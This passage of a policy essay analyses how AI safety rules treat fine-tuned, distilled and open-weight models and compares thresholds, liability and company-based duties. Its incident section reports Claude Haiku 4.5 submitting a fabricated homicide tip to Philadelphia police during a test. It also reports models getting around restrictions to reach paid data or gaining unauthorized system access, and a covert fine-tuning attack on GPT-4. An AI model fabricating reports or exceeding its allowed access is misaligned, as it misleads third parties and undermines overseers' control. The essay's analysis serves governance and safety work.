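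Effective compute was hard to use as a measure, however. Anthropic called it an open research question and planned to track it on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. A large gain in virology alone could have gone unnoticed in the average. The six-month trigger covered improvements the company could not measure, and it could apply to models already on the market. Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month, so a model could go roughly seven months between full assessments.

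Google checks for a "material capability change" after a round of post-training. As with models behind the frontier, it starts with basic facts and general benchmark scores, and it may add quick versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It does a full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The second condition is sensible, because a model far below a threshold can improve a lot without becoming dangerous. But Google sets no numbers for either condition. If its earlier reasoning was wrong, Google might also fail to see that a new result undermines that reasoning.

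The Code's condition is close to Google's second one. Its examples of relevant changes include further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies. The Code is the strictest of the three about timing, and its condition is broad enough to include an outsider's discovery if the company learns of it.

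California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations at first and then 6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model. The developer must also issue a new release report for a "substantially modified" version of a covered model. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, but they must explain in their frameworks how they decide.

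An outsider who fine-tunes the same model appears to have no duties under California's law. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so the computing power someone else used to train the original model doesn't count toward the outsider's total.

Retesting works best when the developer can act on the result. If a model on the developer's own servers turns out to be over the threshold, the developer can add filters, limit access or withdraw it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to replace such a model with one below the threshold if no adequate interim protection was available. A developer that has released a model's weights can only publish a warning and stop distributing the files.

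### The EU's one-third guideline for modifiers

A regulator can also place duties on whoever modifies a model. Under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes that model's provider, the party that owes the legal duties. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines under which a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

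A modifier that crosses this line takes on the basic duties for general-purpose models, but only for the modification. It must document what it changed, follow a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

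Consider a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a modifier who uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune it:

one-third line = 3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25

share of the line used = 10^22 ÷ 10^25 = 1/1,000

The fine-tuning uses a thousandth of the compute needed to meet the criterion, so it triggers no duties, however much it changes the model's capability. On an H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the work would take about 7,000 hours and cost about $28,000 at $4 an hour. Meeting the criterion would cost about $28 million.

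The guideline makes more sense as a measure of data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the parameters cancel out and the criterion becomes whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. If the model in the example has 200 billion parameters, its original training used 25 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 8.3 trillion. The fine-tuning would have used 8.3 billion.

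The European Commission chose a relative line because the same data takes more compute to learn on a larger model, and because it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models. The relative line also suits the duties on copyright and data summaries, which matter more when a modifier adds a lot of data. But dangerous knowledge takes up little text. In the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the longest attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/600 of the one-third line for that model. No specialist field has published anything close to 8.3 trillion tokens.

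The EU threshold for modifiers also rises with the compute used to train the original model. If that model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a modifier could add nearly 10^26 more without meeting the EU criterion. That is about California's threshold for the total training compute of a frontier model. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't.

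The guidelines treat a provider's own later training, however large, as part of the same model's life, and the provider's duties continue throughout. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which passes the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the provider must notify the Commission. If an outsider added the same amount, they wouldn't meet the criterion for becoming a provider, even if the resulting model were identical, because the added compute is less than a third of the original (about 2.67 × 10^24).

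Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm analysis, points out that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's successive changes add up. It advises modifiers to keep a running total. The question is even harder when several companies modify a model in turn. Three companies could each use 30% of the original compute to modify the same weights, for a total of 90%, and each could argue that it had stayed below the threshold.

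Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a modifier add a great deal of capability while staying below the compute threshold, because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the compute criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. It could in principle treat a much smaller modification as significant, because the test is whether the model has changed significantly and compute is only an indication of that. But a summary on the Commission's website says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A modifier that used a thousandth of that threshold could reasonably believe it had no duties.

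When someone else's changes to a model fall below the threshold, Orrick infers that the original provider stays responsible for compliance. The Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider about them, so Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports and secure audit rights. This is difficult for open models, because the Act's open-source exemptions depend on a license that lets people modify the model freely. The Commission allows reasonable safety restrictions in such licenses, however.

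The EU has only recently begun to enforce these duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Most modifiers don't count as providers under the guideline, so the office has no provider duties to enforce against them.

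### Judging a modified model by its behavior

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a more direct test that compares how the original and modified models behave. One version measures the change in behavior, and the other predicts it from facts about the modification. They prepared the study for the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, which published it in October 2025, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

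One direct way to compare models is to rate each one's capability in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest difference. Two hypothetical modifications show why the choice matters.

| Modification | Sum of the differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 0.3 in each of four domains | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Gains 1.0 in one domain and nothing in the others | 1.0 | 1.0 |

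Only the broad improvement would produce a new model if a regulator set the limit for the sum at 1.1, and only the narrow one would if it set the limit for the largest difference at 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum, partly because successive gains add up correctly. Three changes that each add 0.5 come to 1.5, so a chain of modifiers couldn't avoid the limit as long as the regulator always compared the latest version with the original.

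The other direct measure compares the two models' answers to individual questions. It adjusts for the agreement that would arise by chance between two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the original model answers 60% of a set of four-choice questions correctly and the modified one 80%. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on about 51% of the questions, giving the same correct answer on 48% and the same wrong answer on nearly 3%. If the original and modified models agree on 70%, their similarity is about 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the similarity fell below some limit.

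For dangerous capabilities, comparing answers is the better choice, because a regulator could use questions on virology or hacking. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor the capability levels because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. They acknowledge that this measure wouldn't count a model as new if it improved at only a few specific tasks. But learning to troubleshoot virus experiments is that kind of improvement, and it might barely change any of the four broad levels.

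Neither measure is enough by itself. A low similarity score shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less capable or more dangerous. The capability levels don't measure what a model is willing to do, so a modifier could remove every refusal without changing them. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave measuring these tendencies to later work.

Testing every modified model would also be expensive, so the second version of the proposal would use cheaper signs, such as the amount of computing or data used in fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments to find out how well these signs predict changes in behavior. Such experiments would be valuable whatever rule the EU adopts, because they could show whether one third is close to the right figure. The study leaves the choice of limits to policymakers.

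The AI Act applies the concept of "substantial modification" to high-risk AI systems, which are products built for sensitive uses. It covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that becomes high-risk because someone repurposes it. The concept is hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have no single intended purpose.

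### Duties that depend on what the modifier did

Williams and colleagues suggest a rule that relies less on compute. A modifier would have duties if the original model was already regulated and at least one of two further conditions held:

- The modifier knowingly or intentionally changed the model's safeguards in a significant way.
- The modifier had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Examples are a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of computing.

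The modifier would then have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken adequate measures against it. The fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations would trigger these duties if it removed the model's refusals, or if the modifier saw a large gain on dangerous tasks. A company that adapted the same model to summarize contracts would normally have neither duty.

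This fits the danger much better than the one-third guideline, but it depends on what modifiers know and admit. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards without the modifier noticing, and a criminal group won't register. There are also many modifiers. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Williams and colleagues would begin with duties on original developers and voluntary guidance for modifiers, then add duties for some modifiers if evidence of harm accumulates. So far they have found few verified cases of a modification causing concrete harm.

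I expect such a rule to have the most effect on companies that distribute modified models openly under their own names. These companies are easier to find than private users, and regulating them would also limit what later modifiers could build on.

### Restricting who may fine-tune

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can control fine-tuning directly. It can check customers' identities, screen their training data, limit how much they train, and test the resulting model before they use it. Williams and colleagues report that many developers already monitor customers' activity and restrict some modifications.

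Responsibility is also easier to assign when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service. The European Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the change is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer's continuing duties cover it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of later guidance, reports that duties can shift depending on how much the model is modified and who controls the result.

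Controls on fine-tuning can fail. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it followed harmful instructions. Developers should therefore test the fine-tuned model as well as screen the data. Anthropic warned in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that a model might be unable to pass the company's tests of resistance to misuse if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation.

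Restrictions also burden legitimate users. Monitoring may require the developer to store customers' data for long periods. A developer could also cite safety as a reason to refuse competitors access, or ban fine-tuning to avoid liability. People who modify models do useful work, including on safety and cyberdefense, that the original developer may lack the knowledge or time to do.

### A stricter test for open weights

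The developer of an open-weight model can't use most of these controls after release, so there is reason to demand stronger evidence beforehand. Suppose a model pushed over the threshold causes 10 units of harm a year. If the model is closed and the developer detects the problem and withdraws it within three months, the harm is 2.5 units. If the weights are public and people use them for four years, the harm is 40 units. A society willing to accept an expected loss of 0.5 units could therefore tolerate a 20% chance that the closed model is pushed over the threshold, but only a 1.25% chance for the open one.

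These numbers are invented, and the closed model's advantage shrinks if its developer is slow to notice misuse. But evidence that justifies releasing a model through an interface can be far too weak to justify releasing its weights. A stricter test could require worst-case fine-tuning with a generous budget, a buffer meant to last for years and an outside review. The developer could also offer the model through an interface for several months, then publish the weights only if nothing alarming emerged.

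Existing rules only partly follow this logic. Google's framework lets the company openly release a model that has reached a critical capability level, without the recommended security for its weights, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't specify how to weigh them. EU law imposes fewer requirements on open-source models than on closed ones, unless the open-source models pose systemic risk. Requiring less paperwork is reasonable, since anyone can inspect an open model, but the lighter rules give developers no reason to test more carefully before a release they can't undo.

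The main objection to a stricter test is that it would delay or prevent the release of useful models. Outside researchers need model weights for some kinds of safety work, and companies with confidential data may want to run models on their own machines. These needs are a good reason to limit the stricter test to models that worst-case fine-tuning could plausibly bring near a threshold.

### The rules under three forms of release

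The table applies each rule to the same model in three cases. In the first, customers can use the model only through an interface. In the second, they can also pay to fine-tune it on the developer's servers. In the third, anyone can download the weights.

| Rule | Interface only | Paid fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify by potential capability | Consider better prompts, tools and theft of the weights | Also consider what customers could teach the model | Assume a skilled modifier with a large budget |
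| Wider safety buffer | Must last until the next test | Must also cover customers' fine-tuning | Must last as long as people use the weights |
| Retest after changes | Effective, because the developer can add safeguards | Effective if the developer also tests customers' versions | Can reveal a danger but can't remove the copies |
| One-third guideline | Customers can't change the weights | Customers will almost never reach the line | Few modifiers will reach the line, and some will be hard to find |
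| Judge by changed behavior | The developer compares successive versions | The developer can compare each customer's version | A modifier or regulator has to run the tests |
| Duties based on what the modifier did | Little to cover, unless prompts and tools count | The developer can help to identify modifiers | Reaches companies that publish models, but not secretive users |
| Restrict fine-tuning | The developer offers none | Identity checks, limits, and screening of data and results | License terms only |
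| Stricter release test | Less necessary while the developer can withdraw access | Necessary if customers can download the result | The last point at which the developer has control |

In the example at the start of this section, the other company could not have fine-tuned the model through an ordinary interface. If it had paid for fine-tuning on the developer's servers, the developer could have tested the new version, seen the score of 63 and applied the heavier safeguards before anyone used it. With open weights, the $30,000 modification would have been far too small to meet the EU's one-third criterion, and California's law would not have covered the company that made it. A 15-point buffer or a serious attempt at worst-case fine-tuning could have caught the problem, but only before the developer published the weights.

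## Whether less capable models should face lighter duties

Every rule for later fine-tuning takes for granted that a model below the threshold should face lighter duties in the first place. The case for this has four premises:

1. Heavy duties are costly, especially for small developers and open research.
2. Safeguards against a harm achieve little on a model that can't cause it.
3. A developer can show well enough that a model lacks the ability.
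4. The inability will last, or someone will notice when it ends.

These premises support dropping safeguards against particular harms, such as filters for questions about biological weapons, but not exempting a weak model from every duty.

### What the heavier duties cost

A full assessment costs roughly the same whoever makes the model. A $2 million assessment would take 10% of annual revenue at a start-up that earns $20 million, but 0.04% at a company that earns $5 billion. Other costs, such as monitoring, grow as the model is used more. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. That estimate leaves out any delays and the staff who build and run the monitoring.

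A university group that publishes a model's weights for others to study can't also protect those weights from theft, so a strict security duty would end the project. Some of the projects lost would be safety research. The experiments on filtering dangerous text out of training data, for example, depended on researchers who could train their own models and then attack them.

Filters also burden users, because almost all requests about biology are legitimate. If ten out of ten million requests are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will stop nine malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If the model couldn't have helped with the nine, the filter blocks the 10,000 legitimate requests without preventing any harm.

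In June 2026, Anthropic had trouble with this balance over safeguards that limited what Claude Fable 5 would do for people developing frontier language models. At first, users could not see when these safeguards were active. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters.

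A large company, however, pays much of the expense only once. OpenAI expects most of its releases to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it built for earlier models. Anthropic suggests that a developer could provide one risk analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. The cost argument is therefore strong for a start-up or a university, but weaker for a large company's small model, where the main remaining drawback is inconvenience to users.

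### Harms that thresholds leave out

A model that can't help with weapons may still do harm that nobody thought to list. OpenAI's framework shows how a list can leave harms out. It closely tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't meet these criteria, and said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political manipulation.

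In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that harm from a very persuasive model could be impossible to undo in practice, because the model might persuade the people who could stop it. He also criticizes OpenAI for no longer treating unknown dangers as a separate category.

Other companies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. The scores cover only what companies have published, so some may do more in practice.

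This objection is most serious for the most capable models. Mowshowitz accepts that listing dangers one by one can work for models that do only things people can anticipate, but expects it to fail once models surpass human intelligence. When a model is well behind the frontier, stronger models have come before it, so people have probably already discovered many of the surprising things it can do. Its developer can rely on a list more safely than a frontier developer can, as long as someone keeps looking for dangers to add.

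Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. If a chatbot's advice seriously injures one user in 100,000 each year, that is 5,000 people a year with 500 million users, but one person every ten years with 10,000 users. A weapons threshold would treat the two cases alike. But weapons filters wouldn't prevent these injuries, so the remedy is a separate duty that applies above a certain number of users. The European Commission already considers user numbers when it decides whether to designate a model.

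A regulator that examines models one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If 200 models each add half a unit of harm and the limit is one unit per model, all of them pass, even though their total could be 100 units. The real total is usually much smaller, because an attacker mostly relies on the best model available and gains little from a 200th model of the same ability.

An attacker can get more help from several models than from one if the models fail at different things. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of solving a problem that has stopped an attacker. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Models trained on similar text tend to share weaknesses, so the true figure would probably be lower. A developer that tests only its own model would not discover this effect, which is a reason for a public body to test freely available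 models together.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released under its lighter ASL-2 safeguards, caused a real problem unrelated to weapons. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, which Haiku 4.5 filled in and submitted.

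The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, destructive submissions and the use of accounts or personal data, but not submitting forms in general.

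Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the test, and told the police nine days later. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar incidents, such as models getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. The company judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

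ASL-3's heavier weapons safeguards would not have prevented the false tip, because neither its biological filters nor its protection against theft would stop a model from filling in a form. A more accurate capability test wouldn't have helped either, because the task takes little ability. Anthropic had tested Haiku 4.5's general behavior before release, but no set of tests can cover every website a model might visit.

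A simple rule against submitting anything to real websites during tests would have prevented the incident. Developers could run such tests on copies of websites or block submissions. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

A duty to review test logs promptly could have revealed the tip within days, but such reviews can be large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a review that followed cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but left out a set containing another incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The company found no further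 cases as serious. It published these results 19 days before it found the false tip, which it considers much less severe. A small developer couldn't afford a search on this scale, but it would also have far fewer logs.

Faster reporting would have helped less. California's duty to report critical safety incidents probably wouldn't cover a false tip that went to spam. A rule requiring Anthropic to tell the police as soon as it found the tip would have saved at most nine days.

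Anthropic's policy includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to check them for problems, including worrying behavior by the company's own models. But the policy lists this plan under the threshold for automated AI research, which Haiku 4.5 is far below. Log review would make more sense as a duty on any company that lets models act on real systems, whatever those models score on capability tests.

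### Weak tests and models just below the threshold

Lighter duties for less capable models give developers a reason to want low scores on dangerous-capability tests. Because a developer usually chooses and runs the test itself, it can get a low score by not trying very hard to find out what the model can do. Outsiders have little power to check. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and none got more than 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation methods. All twelve got zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

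A regulator could deter weak testing without imposing the heavy duties on every model. It could set a minimum standard for elicitation, repeat a sample of the tests, and fine developers whose results were misleadingly low. If a weak test saves a developer $5 million and the regulator repeats one test in ten, the fine must exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable, even if a repeated test always exposes it.

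A developer could also aim for a score just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and the duties above it cost $10 million. Releasing a model that scores 61 instead of one that scores 59 is then worthwhile only if it earns at least $10 million more. The rule has worked if the developer responds by making a less dangerous model. But if the developer removes only the knowledge that the test measures, the model may be as dangerous as before.

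Several smaller steps would weaken this incentive. If the $10 million came in four equal steps at 45, 50, 55 and 60 points, crossing any one threshold would cost only $2.5 million. Google's tracked capability levels partly do this by imposing some duties before a model reaches the critical levels. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding duties may be sensible for automated AI research. However, developers and regulators would have more thresholds to define and more borderline results to argue about.

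### Safeguards that arrive too late

An accurate test result may become outdated because fine-tuning can later raise a model's capability. Lighter duties are therefore easier to defend for a closed model, which the developer can retest and withdraw, than for an open-weight one. A developer's next model may also cross the threshold before the safeguards for it are ready.

If safeguards take nine months to build and scores rise by two points a month, a developer has to start work when its best model is 18 points below the threshold. If it waits until the gap is five points, the safeguards will be about six and a half months late.

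Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's safeguards and pauses for Critical capabilities must come before a model reaches that level. He also thinks companies should already have most of the security measures they plan for High models, before there is a dangerous model to steal. OpenAI's framework is partly in line with this view. The company promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, however, it was still working out its security requirements when the question arose.

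This is a good reason to require early preparation, but it doesn't mean today's weaker models need the finished safeguards. Preparing safeguards is hard to separate completely from using them, though, because developers need to try filters on real traffic to learn how often they block legitimate users, and this is safer with a weaker model. A company building toward the threshold should therefore accept some of the heavier duties early, while one with no plans for a stronger model has much less reason to.

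### The argument from marginal risk

A developer can also ask for lighter duties by arguing that its model's marginal risk is low because people could get the same help from other models. Unlike an inability argument, this argument could excuse even a very dangerous model. It is most plausible for a model well behind the frontier, which probably has several freely available equals.

The policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave room for this argument, but on different conditions.

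| Company | When the argument applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Judge that reducing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google (version 3.1, April 2026) | Publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Consider this along with other factors when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable |
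| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little | Explain the comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to inform the public and encourage regulation |

Google's clause is the loosest because it doesn't require the company to confirm the comparison independently or announce relying on it. Stelling and colleagues found that the clause was new in version 3.0 of the framework. Google doesn't list competitors' safeguards as a factor in judging safeguards on models that could automate AI research, although it may still compare its security with theirs.

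Mowshowitz likes the requirement that OpenAI announce any reduction in safeguards, because it would draw attention to the other developer's carelessness. He would also make OpenAI name that developer. He suggests that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the other one and that its safeguards are clearly more extensive. Otherwise, two companies could each claim to be following the other. He warns that the clause is easy to use as an excuse, especially when the competitor's model is well behind.

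Anthropic focuses more on how it makes and explains the decision. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must both approve it. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

Other commitments in the same policy could raise Anthropic's standards. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay its own highly capable models until it at least matches their protections.

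### The ratchet and the fixed baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that it can work as a ratchet. Stelling and colleagues explain that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline against which others measure themselves. Under a rule that allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, ten successive releases could make the risk 2.6 times as high, and 25 could make it nearly 11 times as high, although each company could truthfully claim to have added little.

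A fixed baseline prevents this. If the rule instead limits total risk to 10% above its 2021 level, the first release uses up the whole allowance and a second would break the rule. Because OpenAI's lower biological threshold has a 2021 baseline, a competitor's release can't move an OpenAI model back below High.

The fixed baseline keeps the competitor's release from changing which models count as High, but the marginal-risk clause can still let OpenAI weaken the safeguards for a High model in response to that release. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this weakening, but being slightly better than a careless competitor may not be good enough.

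The objection to static thresholds is also reasonable. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has noted that they could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If dangerous help is available elsewhere, one company's filters may mostly inconvenience its own customers. A sensible compromise would keep the fixed baseline for classifying models and reporting their absolute risk, but let marginal risk affect the safeguards only after outside review.

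The amount of harm a closed model's safeguards prevent also depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. In late 2026, open-weight models lag by months. If misuse of an unprotected closed model would cause 12 units of harm a year, and an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later, the safeguards prevent about 6 units and little after that. The delay is still valuable because defenders can use it to repair software or prepare in other ways.

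Low marginal risk is a weaker excuse when the new model is itself open-weight, because the developer can't add safeguards later. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the biological ability already available in open models. One AI safety researcher who tentatively supported the release still guessed that it would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism on average across possible outcomes, equivalent to a one-in-5,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million people. But the researcher expected the release to prevent more deaths than it caused over the longer term, and thought it would help external safety research.

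The estimate is very rough, but it shows why low marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide the question. A release can be beneficial overall and still cause more expected deaths than most people would accept from an ordinary product. The same researcher thought the number would have been higher if other developers were always at least as careful as OpenAI, so the marginal risk seemed low partly because others had taken less care.

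### Duties on companies, uses and harms

Many of these problems arise because the duties depend on what a single model can do. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company that develops the models instead. A company's revenue or research spending is easier to measure than a dangerous ability, and a new prompting technique doesn't change it. Duties on the company can also cover unreleased models, internal tests and network security. They give a developer no reason to keep a model's score just below a threshold, and they exempt a start-up or university without requiring it to prove that its model is harmless.

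Anthropic already has some commitments that don't depend on any model's test results. It promises to protect employees who report violations of its policy, and to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It also plans to have a third party check roughly once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

Company-based rules can fail to cover a small company that makes a dangerous model, for example by distilling a much stronger one. They can also burden a large company whose models are all harmless. California's SB 53 is a hybrid that considers both revenue and training compute.

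A second alternative is to regulate particular uses. A supplier of synthetic DNA can screen orders regardless of which model helped the customer, and a company that lets AI agents act on the open web can prevent them from submitting certain forms. Such rules still work after someone has fine-tuned a model, and they place few limits on research. But they don't reach people who avoid regulated services, such as a criminal group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines to plan cyberattacks.

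Liability would instead make a developer pay for harm after it happens, so the developer of a harmless model would pay nothing. A developer usually knows its model better than a regulator does, and liability lets it choose the cheapest effective precautions, including ones against harms that no legislator anticipated.

Liability works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $20 million in assets and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $2,000 a year, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers could price the risk. Liability also requires victims to prove that the model contributed to the harm.

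The table shows how each approach would handle four cases.

| Case | Capability threshold | Duty on the company | Duty on the use | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's small model sends a false tip during a test | No effect | Could require log review and safer testing | Could prohibit unsupervised submissions | Little effect, because the damage is so small |
| A start-up distills a model that can help a novice make a known weapon | Requires safeguards if someone tests the model properly | Probably exempts the start-up | Can block some purchases of materials | Limited by the start-up's assets |
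| A criminal group fine-tunes an open-weight model for cyberattack | Helps only if the original developer allowed for this before release | Reaches only the original developer | Little effect on private use | Depends on finding the group or blaming the original developer |
| A popular chatbot occasionally gives harmful advice | No effect | Could require monitoring and corrections | Could set standards for fields such as medicine | Gives victims a way to recover losses |

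Capability thresholds are most useful in the start-up's case, where a company-based rule would miss the danger and liability would come too late. They are least useful in the case of the false tip, because even a model far below every weapons threshold can cause trouble when a company connects it to the real world. A law could therefore require the expensive weapons safeguards only for models that may have the relevant ability, but have large developers supervise all their models and report incidents.
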